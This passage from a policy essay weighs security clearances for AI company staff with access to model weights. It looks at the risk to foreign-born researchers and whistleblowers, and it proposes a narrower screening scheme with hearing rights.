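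Some researchers would surely refuse and go to a competitor with looser rules, perhaps in another country. The weapons laboratories had a similar problem after the Wen Ho Lee case, when some Asian American scientists avoided them. The Wire China reported that Ding's lawyers told his jury the government was persecuting him. The jury was not persuaded, but many Chinese researchers may take the possibility of persecution seriously after the failed cases of the China Initiative.

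Whistleblowers could lose the most. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI risks. If their jobs had also depended on a clearance, the government could have ended their careers by revoking it, and a court probably would not have reconsidered the decision, as in Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni's case. An AI researcher who publicly opposed a military contract might reasonably fear the same. The RAND team calls for whistleblower protection as early as level 2, before most of the restrictions begin, but a company's promise not to retaliate would not bind the agency that grants clearances.

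A narrow scheme would avoid much of this harm. The government could check only the 170 or so people at each company with special access to weights, plus those in its most sensitive research compartments. The company would screen everyone else. Green-card holders should be eligible, since the weights are not classified and the citizenship rule for clearances need not apply. Anyone who failed would need a right to a hearing that officials could not waive. Congress would probably have to create the scheme, because the existing clearance system does not cover people who guard a private company's secrets.
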